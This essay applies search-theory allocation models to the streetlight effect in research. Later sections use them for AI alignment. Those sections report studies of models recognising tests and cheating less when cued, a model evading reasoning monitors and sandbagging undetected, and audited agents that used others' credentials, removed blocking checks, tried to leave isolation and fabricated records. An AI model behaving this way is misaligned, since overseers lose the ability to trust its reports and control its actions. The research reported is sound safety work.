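# When searching where it is easiest to look becomes an error

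## When is it sensible to search where it is easiest to look?

The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where it is easy to look instead of where the object probably is. Critics of science use the term for researchers who study what they can measure or solve instead of the question they began with, and the complaint appears in medicine, economics, foreign aid and physics. The name comes from an old joke in which a policeman finds a drunk man searching under a streetlight for keys that he dropped in the park. The man explains that he is searching there because the light is better.

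Versions of the joke were in print by the 1920s, and social scientists were using the phrase "the drunkard's search" by the 1960s. The journalist David Freedman introduced the present name in 2010, as a coinage from his book *Wrong*. In Discover's *Why Scientific Studies Are So Often Wrong*, he applied it to scientists who cleanly measure whatever they can and hope it turns out to be relevant. He thought the habit did a great deal of damage, but conceded that scientists often have little choice, because what matters may be extremely hard or impossible to measure.

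The joke works because the drunk knows where his keys are. The Universe of Disco's *Looking under the lamppost* (2023), a short blog post, points out that people often quote it about a different situation, in which nobody knows where the object is. A man who knows he lost his wallet in a dark alley is fooling himself if he searches under the lamp. If he has no idea where he lost it, the lamp is a good place to start, as long as he is prepared to move on to the alley later. Researchers nearly always don't know where to look, so their willingness to move on matters most. Given some estimates, they can calculate how long to stay under the lamp.

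### The basic model of search

The answer comes from search theory, a branch of applied mathematics that grew out of submarine hunting. Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, traces it to the mathematician Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in the US Navy's Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group, who had developed many of its basic concepts by the spring of 1942. They needed to work out how to spread a limited amount of searching over a large sea. Lawrence Stone generalised the results in a 1975 textbook, and the core of the theory has changed little since.

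Divide the ground into areas. Four quantities describe each of them:

- p is the probability that the object is in the area, on what the searcher now knows.
- v is the value of finding it there.
- a is the detection rate: how fast a researcher finds the object, given that it is in the area searched. Its unit is "per researcher-year", so a rate of 0.5 means an average wait of two years and a rate of 0.1 an average wait of ten.
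- z is the effort already spent in the area, in researcher-years.

The expected value of spending z researcher-years in an area is then

p · v · (1 − exp(−a·z))

where exp(−a·z) stands for the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −a·z. The bracket is the chance of having found the object after z years if it is there at all. It starts at zero, climbs steeply and then flattens out just below one.

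The flattening comes from assuming that people search at random. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) goes through Koopman's derivation, in which a ship wanders at random over a stretch of sea. The derivation divides the ship's track into many short segments, each with the same small, independent chance of passing close enough to the target. The ship fails only if every segment misses, so the chance of failure is the product of the segments' miss probabilities, which approaches exp(−a·z) as the segments get shorter. Detection never becomes certain because the ship keeps crossing water it has already covered. Koopman's model did not include v. Iida (1984) gave each place its own reward as well as its own detection rate. This version is the one needed for research, since discoveries differ in worth.

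What a searcher has to decide is where the next unit of effort should go, and for that the total matters less than the marginal value, the expected value that one more unit adds given the effort already spent. It is the slope of the curve above:

p · v · a · exp(−a·z)

The rule is to put the next unit of effort wherever this number is largest. At the start, when z is zero everywhere, the number is p·v·a, so an area that is quick to search can come before a more likely one. Searching the leading area lowers its marginal value until it equals the runner-up's. The searcher then divides further effort between the two so that their marginal values stay equal. Hong (2025), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, calls the quantity a "rate of return", an apt comparison with investment. Engler also points out that an area whose marginal value starts below the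 value shared by the areas being searched gets no effort, even if some people would like every possibility checked.

Search planners used the theory to look for a hydrogen bomb lost off the Spanish coast in 1966 and for the submarine *Scorpion* in 1968. According to INFORMS's *Search Theory* (2017), a profile of Stone in the magazine of the American operations research society, the *Scorpion* team found the wreck within 200 yards of the cell that Richardson's map had marked as most probable. That is better evidence for the map (the p's) than for the allocation rule. A more relevant comparison comes from the hunt for Soviet submarines, when the navy ran a computer planner built on the theory alongside its manual planning. Stone recalls that the chance of detection was about twice as high with the computer. He helped to build the system and was remembering events from several decades earlier,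 so the factor of two is only a rough indication.

Two differences between oceans and research are more worrying. First, Hong treats the detection function as objective, something engineers derive from physics or estimate by repeatedly testing a sensor. Nobody has tested a field of research that way, so in research a is a judgement, just as p is. Second, the exponential curve is an assumption that may not hold in research. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) describes it as fairly realistic for many military searches but a poor fit for others, and works out a rule for the general case. In the exponential model, the first hour in an area is always the most productive. A research field that yields nothing until people have spent five years building instruments does not behave like that, and putting a little effort into such a field may be worse than either a serious commitment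 or none.

### Ten researcher-years and two areas

Suppose the object is in one of two areas. In the easy area, under the streetlight, a searcher can quickly find and recognise the object if it is there. In the hard area, it takes long to find or is difficult to recognise. The probability that the object is in the easy area is 0.3, with a detection rate of 0.5, and the probability that it is in the hard area is 0.7, with a detection rate of 0.1. A find is worth 1 in either area, so the expected value of a search equals its chance of success.

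Although the object is more than twice as likely to be in the hard area, the first researcher-year should go to the easy one, where searching is five times as fast. The marginal value of searching is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 per researcher-year in the easy area, compared with 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 in the hard area.

The easy area is the better place to search only at first. After about a year and a half of fruitless work, its marginal value has fallen to 0.07, the same as the hard area's. Updating the probabilities leads to the same conclusion. Finds come quickly in the easy area, so a year and a half without one lowers the probability that the object is there from 30% to one in six and raises the probability for the hard area to five in six. One sixth times 0.5 equals five sixths times 0.1, so the two areas are now equally attractive, and the best plan from then on is to spend five of every six hours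 in the hard one.

With ten researcher-years in all, the condition that both areas end on the same marginal value is

0.15 · exp(−0.5·z) = 0.07 · exp(−0.1·(10 − z))

where z is the time spent in the easy area. Taking logarithms gives z ≈ 2.9, which leaves 7.1 years for the hard area. The chance of success is then 59%. The table sets this beside the two pure strategies and beside other budgets.

| Researcher-years available | Best split (easy / hard) | Chance of success with the best split | Everything in the easy area | Everything in the hard area |
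|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 0 | 12% | 12% | 7% |
| 5 | 2.1 / 2.9 | 37% | 28% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.9 / 7.1 | 59% | 30% | 44% |
| 20 | 4.6 / 15.4 | 82% | 30% | 61% |

Someone with only one year to search should spend it under the streetlight. With five years, searching only under the streetlight and searching only in the park work equally well. With ten, searching only under the streetlight is the worst of the three strategies, because its chance of success can't exceed 30%. Ten years there almost settle whether the object is in that area, so an eleventh would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the overall chance of success, while a first year in the park would add nearly seven points. Searching only in the park for ten years also does badly, at 44%, because it skips the area that is easiest to search. In this example, someone with ten years should therefore start under the streetlight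 and later move to the park.

A searcher does not need to know the budget in advance. Engler reports Koopman's result that if a search fails and more effort becomes available, the best way to add it leads to the same totals as if all the effort had been available from the start. A group that divides its first five years in the best way, finds nothing and wins funding for five more will end up spending 2.9 and 7.1 years on the two areas, the same as if it had been funded for ten years at once. This is useful in research, where hardly anyone knows how long the money will last. It also means that the group in this example can justify searching only the easy area by saying "we are only at the beginning" for the first year and a half, but not after that.

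The drunk is an extreme case because he remembers losing the object in the park, so he puts the chance that it is in the easy area at roughly zero. With these detection rates, a searcher should look in the easy area first only if the chance that the object is there exceeds one in six. If that chance is below about 7%, a searcher with ten years should never look there.

The model leaves out what a searcher loses by switching from one region to another. Richardson, surveying the field in 1986, listed this among the problems that were still intractable. A ship loses fuel and time. A scientist who changes fields gives up much of their training, which is a respectable reason to stay somewhat longer than the formula says but a weaker reason to send new people into the same field.

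### Two defences of the habit

The best-known defence comes from GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. The economist Martin Ravallion had complained that randomised trials, the favoured way of evaluating aid, are feasible only for some kinds of project. Researchers can't randomise a dam or a trade policy on any reasonable scale, so most of the evidence is about projects that suit the method. He wanted some central planning of what gets evaluated. GiveWell's *In defense of the streetlight effect*, published in 2011, disagreed. It argued that most studies in social science are too weak to show anything, and that telling researchers to study important questions with methods that can't answer them only produces more such studies. It is better, on this view, to let researchers work where they are good at it. In terms of the model, a detection rate near zero makes p·v·a tiny even when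 v is large.

GiveWell then objected that the parable has only one set of keys. It argued that aid workers have many keys to look for, and that much of the ground is still unsearched, both under the lamp and beyond it.

That point is valid, but it depends on the size of the easy area rather than the number of keys. With three keys in the easy area and seven in the hard one, and the same detection rates as before, the best split of ten years is still 2.9 in the easy area and 7.1 in the hard one. If the easy area is ten times as large and holds ten times as many keys, any given key takes ten times as long to find. The marginal value of searching there then starts at the same level as before but declines so slowly that the easy area remains the better place for fifteen years, so a searcher with ten years should spend them all there. GiveWell's defence therefore rests on the factual claim that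 the easily searched part of the aid world was still mostly unexplored, which can be true in one decade but not the next.

The post also argues that research on easier questions can help with harder ones as a side effect. GiveWell guessed that research on cheap and convenient contraception had done far more for women's empowerment than studies of how to empower women in poor countries, which had perhaps taught outsiders little of general use. Likewise, the engineers behind the internet may have done more for political engagement than the people who study it. The examples are appealing, and GiveWell is open about guessing, but it picked them after the research had succeeded. To know whether research on easier questions generally helps with harder ones, one would also have to count the research that had no such side effects, which GiveWell doesn't try to do.

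A reader commenting on the post pointed out a weakness in the argument, which is that the problem without a tested solution may be vastly larger than the problem with one. He named pandemics and climate change as examples. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, replied that the reasoning was sound and that some programmes are important enough to deserve funding even when nobody can evaluate them. He also agreed with the reader that few things are ten times as bad as malaria, AIDS or extreme poverty. They therefore agreed on the logic but left open how v compares between the areas. Karnofsky added that GiveWell was advising individual donors, who are worse placed than governments and large funders to take big risks. This sensibly narrows the defence, since a small donor can support tested programmes in good conscience if somebody else is funding work on the problems without tested solutions.

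*In Defense of the Streetlight*, a 2019 blog post by the physicist 4gravitons, offers the other defence. He admits that people in his field spend most of their time on a theory they know can't describe the real world, and that string theorists prove things about universes curved the opposite way from ours because the mathematics is easier there. He argues that scientists, unlike drunks, build technology. The space of all theories of gravity is too vast to search by groping, so a searcher needs something like night-vision goggles. It is much better to build them under the streetlight, because anyone who assembles them in the dark will drop the screws. A pair tested only in good light will probably disappoint in the park, but by then the builder knows how goggles go together and can adjust them in the dark.

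A commenter on the post adds another reason. Some questions don't depend on the feature in which the convenient universe differs from the real one, so an answer found in the convenient universe also holds in the real one.

In the model, toolmaking means that effort in the easy area raises the detection rate in the hard one, an effect that the basic formula leaves out. If three years in the easy area doubled the hard area's rate from 0.1 to 0.2, seven years in the hard area would then bring the total chance of success to 76% instead of 59%. But nearly all of that gain comes during those seven years. A toolmaker who spends all ten years in the easy area still has only a 30% chance, unless somebody else uses the tools to search the hard area. The physicist declines to defend the habit in general and says that scientists do sometimes trick themselves into thinking that they can solve an easy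 problem when they need to solve a hard one. His argument and GiveWell's are good reasons to search the easy area at a given time, but not to stay there forever.

### What counts as an error

Searching where it is easiest to look is an error when the searcher could at the time have put the same effort into something else with a better expected result for the search's goal.

The word "expected" means that bad luck alone doesn't make a search an error. Suppose the object in the two-area example is in the hard area. The best split then finds it with a probability of 51%, while ten years spent entirely in the hard area would have found it with a probability of 63%. The split was the worse plan in hindsight, but nobody could have known that in advance. Hong (2026) makes this point precise in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*. The standard plan maximises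 the chance of detection calculated from the searcher's own probabilities, but another plan can have a better chance given where the target really is. Hong argues that the problem of finding a plan that is best in this true sense at every moment is unsolvable. Hong also proves that, under the standard plan, both the true and the subjective probability of detection approach one as the search goes on.

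Searchers who rely on their own probabilities can talk themselves into convenient ones. A researcher who wants to search where it is easiest need only decide that the object is probably there. Koopman himself objected to subjective probabilities, according to the INFORMS profile, and Stone's answer was that the theory is hard to apply without them. Stone seems right, since a search with plentiful data on where such objects turn up would hardly need the theory. Still, the evidence has to support the estimates, and adjusting p to favor a preferred project does not make the project sensible.

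The phrase "the goal that the search serves" is also important. A scientist who spends ten years in the easy area may publish steadily and earn a professorship. But if the work was funded to find a treatment, the search should not be judged by those results.

A group can also make this error when each member chooses sensibly. Suppose ten researchers have one year each, and none knows what the others are doing. Each has a 12% chance of success in the easy area and a 7% chance in the hard one, so each picks the easy area. Together they have a 30% chance of success, but they would have had a 59% chance if three had searched the easy area and seven the hard one. More information doesn't necessarily help. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a laboratory experiment in which participants who learned the value of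 one enticing project earned less and made fewer breakthroughs, because more of them left it to others to try something new.

The advice to start in the easy area and leave on time depends on four assumptions. If any one of them is false, searching the easy area becomes an error, and the kind of error depends on which assumption is false.

1. A find is worth about as much in the easy area as in the hard one, which is untrue if the most important problems are also the hardest to detect.
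2. Whoever finds something can tell whether it is the object, which is untrue if false finds, results that people take for the thing sought although they are not it, pass for progress.
3. Searchers count everybody's effort when they judge what more work in an area would add, and if they count only their own, they crowd into a place where another pair of hands is worth almost nothing.
4. Searchers choose by what a find would do for the goal, and if pay and reputation depend on progress that others can measure, they have reason to choose by that instead.

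## What if the most important problems are the hardest to detect?

The advice to start in the easy area assumed that a find is worth about as much there as anywhere else. If problems that are harder to detect matter more, researchers should start with them only if importance rises faster than the detection rate falls. People who complain about the streetlight effect usually think researchers should start with the hardest problems to detect because those matter most, but a negative correlation between importance and ease of detection isn't enough to justify that.

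### How steep is steep enough?

In the two-area example, where a find is worth 1 in either area, the first researcher-year is worth 0.15 in the easy area and 0.07 in the hard one. If a find in the hard area is instead worth v, the first year there is worth 0.07·v, which exceeds 0.15 only if v is greater than about 2.14. So if finds in the hard area are twice as valuable, a searcher should still start in the easy area, even though the critics are right that the more important problem is harder to detect.

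| Value of a find in the hard area (easy area = 1) | Where to start | Best split of ten years (easy / hard) | Ten years in the easy area only, as a share of the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy area | 2.9 / 7.1 | 51% |
| 2 | Easy area | 1.8 / 8.2 | 31% |
| 3 | Hard area | 1.1 / 8.9 | 22% |
| 5 | Hard area | 0.25 / 9.75 | 13% |
| 10 | Hard area | 0 / 10 | 7% |

The threshold of 2.14 determines only where a searcher should spend the first year, and the best split of ten years changes smoothly on either side of it. When v is 5, the searcher should spend about eight and a half years in the hard area before starting on the easy one. When v is above 5.8, the searcher should spend all ten years in the hard area.

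Misjudging v reduces the total value of finds less than one might expect. Someone who thinks all finds are equally valuable, when v is really 5, will split the ten years into 2.9 and 7.1 and still get about 90% of the best possible result. Someone who makes the opposite mistake, planning for a v of 5 when finds are equally valuable, loses about a fifth of the best possible result. Someone who stays in the easy area for all ten years when v is 5 loses 87%. Reaching the hard area at some point therefore matters much more than starting there.

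The threshold has a general form. Suppose that the object is equally likely to be in any of several areas, and that the value of a find rises as the detection rate falls, according to

v = a^(−k)

where k measures the steepness. The marginal value at the start, p·v·a, is then p·a^(1−k). If k is below 1, this number is largest where a is largest, so the easiest area comes first. If k is above 1, the easiest area comes last.

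If detection is a hundred times slower in one area than in another and k is 0.5, finds in the slower area are ten times as valuable, but the first year of searching there still yields only a tenth as much value. Ranking the areas by importance would exactly reverse the ranking by ease, giving a rank correlation of −1, but the easiest area would still come first. The order changes only if finds in the slower area are more than a hundred times as valuable.

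When k is exactly 1, all areas are equally worth searching at the start, but the value of further searching falls faster in the easy ones. If the detection rate is 0.5 in an easy area and 0.1 in a hard one, the hard area should get five of every six hours.

The threshold also depends on how likely the object is to be in each area. With equal probabilities and these two detection rates, a find in the hard area would have to be worth more than 5 times as much as one in the easy area. In the two-area example, the threshold is only 2.14 because the object is more likely to be in the hard area. If the probability for the hard area were 0.07 instead of 0.7, the threshold would be 21.

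### Why important problems might be hard to see

Engineers mostly improve things by iteration. They build something, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) asked when this process breaks down in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. He argued that people can probably fix the problems they can see, so the fatal ones are likely to be those that iteration misses. His examples and later work suggest three ways in which important problems can be hard to see.

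**People repair visible faults first.** Suppose a product has 100 faults. Half are serious, half are visible, and the two properties are unrelated, so 25 faults are both serious and visible. Customers complain most about those 25, and the company repairs them. None of the remaining visible faults is serious, but half of the hidden ones are. Seriousness and visibility are now negatively correlated, although serious faults were originally no harder to see than minor ones.

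Attempts to remove faults can also hide them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers fix some errors, but they can earn the money more easily by letting the program fail without sending a message. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same effect. In this common training method, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This removes faults that the raters notice and favours faults that they systematically overlook. The model doesn't need to be clever or deceptive for this to happen.

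*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to alignment research done by AI agents. It argues that training agents for human approval concentrates their errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, which could lead to convincing but misleading safety assessments.

Wentworth goes further and concludes that people who want to reduce the danger should mostly ignore the cases that iteration can handle. In the model, this amounts to multiplying the value of a find in the easy area by the chance that nobody else would have made it. In the two-area example, it is better to search the hard area first when that chance is below 47%.

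The argument therefore depends on how often more work on visible faults changes the outcome. Wentworth treats iteration as either working or failing, but it could also nearly work, and then a few more years of research on visible faults might be decisive. He is right about where to start if such cases are rare, but wrong, at least with these detection rates, if they make up half of all cases. His examples show that iteration can fail, but not how often it nearly succeeds.

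A fault may be hard to detect because the model behaves well when it recognises a test and badly when it doesn't. If the model recognises four tests out of five, only one in five can reveal the fault, so a detection rate of 0.5 falls to 0.1. This drop alone would account for the difference between the easy and hard areas in the running example.

Greater capability can make problems both more important and harder to detect. A more capable model can do more damage, which raises v, and it is also better at recognising tests, which lowers a. At the extreme, a system could tamper with the instruments people use to check it. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) gives this as a case in which problems become undetectable. The detection rate is then zero, so more checks with the same instruments would not help.

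**Some harms appear only after a step that nobody can undo.** Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. Its worst effects on people took decades to show and required use on a large scale, so no laboratory test of the fuel would have revealed them. He also imagines a cheap fusion generator that works as advertised. After its plans are published, people realise that it is easy to turn into a bomb, a danger that testing its power output would not have revealed.

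In such cases the detection rate before the step matters most, because finding the problem afterwards is worth much less, even though it may be obvious by then. Bowkis and colleagues argue that iteration corrects mistakes in most fields, but that in alignment an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned AI before anybody notices the error.

Leaded petrol is an imperfect example of a hard-to-detect problem, because part of the failure came from ignoring existing evidence. By 1924 the additive had killed workers who handled it, and doctors were warning against its sale. Earlier experiments can also be useful even when there is only one attempt at the dangerous step. Researchers can study weaker models, but the value of the results depends on how much those models have in common with the one that matters.

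### When one unsolved part blocks everything

In the calculations so far, every find has had a value of its own. But some goals need all their parts, such as building a bridge, which can't carry traffic if it reaches only nine tenths of the way across a river.

Suppose a goal requires solving two problems, an easy one with a detection rate of 0.5 per year, which takes two years on average, and a hard one with a rate of 0.1, which takes ten. Both have solutions, but either solution alone is worth nothing. A team that works on one problem until it is solved and then on the other has a 54% chance of solving both within ten years, whichever it starts with. A team that solves the easy problem and then moves on to other easy problems will solve one about every two years but will never reach the goal.

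The value of solving the easy problem depends on the chance that somebody solves the hard one. If that chance is 5%, the easy solution is worth a twentieth of the whole prize. It is also a poor measure of progress. After two years the team may have solved half of the problems but done only a sixth of the work it should expect. If the team doubts that the hard problem has a solution, it should start with that one, because if it fails, it can skip the easy one.

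If there really is a bottleneck, it therefore produces a much steeper relationship than any of the causes above. GiveWell's defence, that there are many sets of keys to look for, fits goals whose parts are useful separately. For example, a vaccine that protects half of the people who take it is worth having. AI safety measures could each remove some of the risk, or they could all be worthless without a solution to one central problem. Wentworth assumes something close to the second view when he accuses alignment researchers of avoiding plausible bottlenecks.

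### When the correlation comes from what people leave out

Researchers can also see a negative correlation between importance and ease where none exists. Suppose there are 100 problems, and ease and importance are independent:

| | Important | Unimportant |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | 25 | 25 |
| Hard to detect | 25 | 25 |

Hardly anyone pays attention to a problem that is both hard and unimportant. Nobody applies for money to work on it, and textbooks leave it out. If all 25 problems in the bottom right cell are ignored, 75 remain. All of the remaining hard problems are important, compared with half of the easy ones. The correlation between ease and importance is −0.5 among these 75 problems, although it is zero among the original 100. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946 using hospital patients.

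Every hard problem on the list is important, but it is a mistake to treat difficulty as a sign of importance in a new problem that nobody has screened yet. Such a problem has a 50% chance of being important whether it is easy or hard. Once a researcher knows how important a problem is, its difficulty is no reason to favor it. If two problems are equally important and equally likely to have a solution, the easier one should come first.

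Where important problems are rare, this artefact can persuade a field to start with the hard problems merely because it has forgotten the unimportant hard ones. Suppose an important problem is worth 10 and an unimportant one 1. If half the problems are important, the easy problems on the list are worth 5.5 on average and the hard ones 10. The ratio is 1.8, well below 5, the threshold with equal probabilities and the usual detection rates. But if only one problem in ten is important, the average for the easy problems falls to 1.9 while the average for the hard ones stays at 10, so the ratio rises to 5.3 and exceeds the threshold.

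The 100-fault example also ended with 75 faults and a correlation of −0.5, but there the missing faults were the visible, serious ones. To tell the two situations apart, one has to find out what happened to the missing problems. If a company has records of repairing serious, visible faults, the correlation among the remaining faults is real and should influence what people work on next. If nobody can name a hard problem that turned out to be unimportant, some such problems are probably missing from the list.

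### How often do AI models recognise a test?

To investigate whether some faults depend on not being seen, researchers can measure how often AI models recognise a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines part of the training of o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. During this part of the training, which aimed to increase capability and came before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not simply learned to mention alignment tests everywhere.

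In a test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined closely, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but showed no significant net change as recognition increased. However, earlier work by the two organisations had found that such remarks did influence how often the finished o3 misbehaved.

Another of their results shows how hard it is to tell whether a fault has been fixed or hidden. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% at a late stage of the capability training to 0.7% in the released model, and reasoning about oversight and rewards fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write down that it was thinking about the test.

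*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked them directly which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest, which fits the suggestion that recognition improves with capability. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from showing almost no recognition of tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

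Li and colleagues measured whether a model can recognise a test when asked. For a fault to stay hidden, the model must also consider unprompted whether it is being tested, and then change its behaviour. The evidence on whether models do this is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) surveys this literature and cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behaviour. The survey also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The evaluator could no longer rule out that this recognition had changed the model's behaviour.

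A newer result suggests a larger effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two versions of Anthropic's Fable model in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. When a line at the start of the prompt told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cheating by Fable 5.2 fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while cheating by Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not built as a trap. If this pattern holds up, tests that look like traps would make the newer model seem more honest than it is. The experiment took a couple of days, and its author calls the findings very tentative.

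Older models can react to such cues as well. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues with ten models. When a cue suggested that somebody might monitor their answers, the models followed a rule about 5 to 50 percentage points more often, depending on the model.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' output described the situation as a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

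This seems to be because the models often misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only approximately match the test cases with real ones. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that a model is hiding a fault whenever it recognises a test. Recognition makes a test less informative, but it can make the model look either better or worse than it is.

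### Can people still read the models' reasoning?

Developers also look for hidden faults by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that this model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

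OpenAI nevertheless considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Taken alone, that result is ambiguous, because Astra could have misbehaved half as often or the monitor could have detected its misbehaviour half as often.

Better behaviour still probably explains most of the drop. The evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade, and OpenAI's monitoring covers what the model does as well as what it writes. But a low number of flags is weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model has more control over its written reasoning, and Astra is also more capable than Sol. This combination of rising v and falling a would make the correlation steeper.

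### The failures that people did see

The most direct evidence against a steep correlation between how important a problem is and how hard it is to detect is that people have already observed serious failures. In 2026, AI companies disclosed cases in which their agents took consequential actions without permission. In a July 2026 post on the safety of long-horizon models, OpenAI describes testing new safeguards on a model that had pursued misaligned actions in internal use, by replaying a small set of the situations in which this had happened. The safeguards caught considerably more of the model's misaligned actions than were caught before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity.

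Later audits found more failures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists adversarial auditing as a third method, alongside fixed tests and the monitoring of training and deployment. The auditors are AI agents that use a large computing budget to look for failures. Infobae reports that these agents caught models using others' credentials, removing checks that blocked them, trying to leave an isolated environment, and fabricating records without telling the user. OpenAI had also disclosed an earlier case in which an agent switched off security alerts after misreading an instruction.

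These faults are serious because they involve a system exceeding its authority or deceiving the people it works for, which is much of what alignment researchers worry about. Developers noticed them while they could still respond, so not every important failure stays hidden until it is too late. The audits also show that people can detect more problems when they invest in better methods, so problems that are hard to detect today need not remain as hard to detect.

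The incidents are much weaker evidence about failures that nobody has noticed. OpenAI replayed situations in which it already knew the model had misbehaved, so success there doesn't show how well the safeguards would catch an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. A list of observed failures would look the same whether few or many others remained hidden.

The experiments also bear mainly on a, the chance of detecting a fault, but the order of search depends just as much on its importance, v, and the probability that it exists, p. Suppose test recognition lowers the detection rate from 0.5 to 0.1. If a hidden fault and a visible one are equally likely to exist, the hidden one should come first only if it is more than five times as important. Someone who compares a loss of human control over AI with an agent that fabricates a record will think the ratio is far higher than five. If the ratio is 100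 and the visible fault has a probability of 0.3, the hidden one should come first if its probability is 2%, but not if it is 1%. No experiment so far can distinguish between those two probabilities.

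## What if some of the finds are false?

A searcher who misses the object loses some time but may find it on the next pass, whereas one who mistakes something else for the object stops looking. If the searcher announces the false find, other people may also stop looking elsewhere and start building on it. The basic model leaves out false finds because it assumes that nobody ever mistakes anything else for the object.

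### How a good test can yield mostly false finds

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. Their test detects 80% of the true hypotheses (its power) and accepts 5% of the false ones (its false-positive rate). They will find 8 of the 10 true hypotheses but also accept about 50 of the 990 false ones, so only about 14% of their finds will be true.

| True hypotheses per 1,000 | Power | Real finds | False finds | Share of finds that are real |
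|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 10 | 80% | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 10 | 20% | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| 10, with every find tested again | 80% | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |

Testing every find a second time takes only 58 more tests, about 6% extra work, and raises the share of finds that are real from 14% to 72%. However, 1.6 of the 8 real finds fail the second test.

This works only if the errors in the two tests are independent. Some false finds come from chance, but others come from a flaw in the method, and a second test with the same method will produce those again. If half of the 50 false finds come from such a flaw, the second test raises the share of real finds only to about 20%.

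### False finds in the two-area example

Suppose the easy area also yields false finds at a rate of 0.2 per researcher-year, the hard area yields none, and the searcher can't tell false finds from real ones. Someone who searches only the easy area and stops at the first find will stop on the real object 21% of the time. The object has a 0.3 probability of being in the easy area, and if it is there, a real find comes first in five cases out of seven (0.3 × 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.21). If it isn't there, any find is false.

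The next table gives the results for a budget of ten researcher-years. Without false finds, the best split had a 59% chance of success.

| Plan | Real find | False find | No find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy area only | 21% | 69% | 10% |
| Easy area for 2.9 years, then hard area for 7.1 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Hard area for 7.8 years, then easy area for 2.2 | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| Easy area first, then hard area, with a one-year check of every find in the easy area | 57% | 0% | 43% |

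Misses do much less damage than false finds. If the searcher missed half of the chances to detect the object in the easy area, the detection rate there would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, but a plan to spend 2.9 years there and 7.1 years in the hard area would still succeed 51% of the time. False finds reduce the plan's success to 38%, because many come early and cancel the work planned for the hard area.

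For the same reason, the order of the search now matters. In the basic model, the chance of success within a fixed budget depends only on the total time spent in each area. But if a false find can end the search, it is better to search the area that produces false finds last, when little searching is left to cut short. This reverses the advice to start under the streetlight, at least for a searcher who can't check whether a find is real.

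The timing of a find also affects how far to trust it. A find on the first day in the easy area has a 43% chance of being real. If the first find comes after five years, the chance is only 8%, because a real one would probably have turned up sooner. Researchers who get a result in a well-searched field should therefore trust it less than they would have trusted an early one.

Checking restores the original order if it is cheap enough. Suppose a check never errs and takes C years. A year of searching in the easy area produces 0.2 false finds on average, so with the checks it really takes 1 + 0.2·C years. The marginal value at the start falls from 0.15 to

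0.15 / (1 + 0.2·C)

which is 0.125 for one-year checks. It drops below the hard area's 0.07 when a check takes more than about 5.7 years, and the searcher should then start in the hard area even though nothing about the detection rates has changed.

With a ten-year budget, slow checks stop being worthwhile well before that. If each takes two years, the chance of success is about 55%, no better than searching the hard area first and checking nothing. But the searcher who checks nothing also has an 18% chance of ending up with a false find and can't tell it from a real one. That is a good reason to do the checks anyway if other people will build on the result.

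### What search theory says about false contacts

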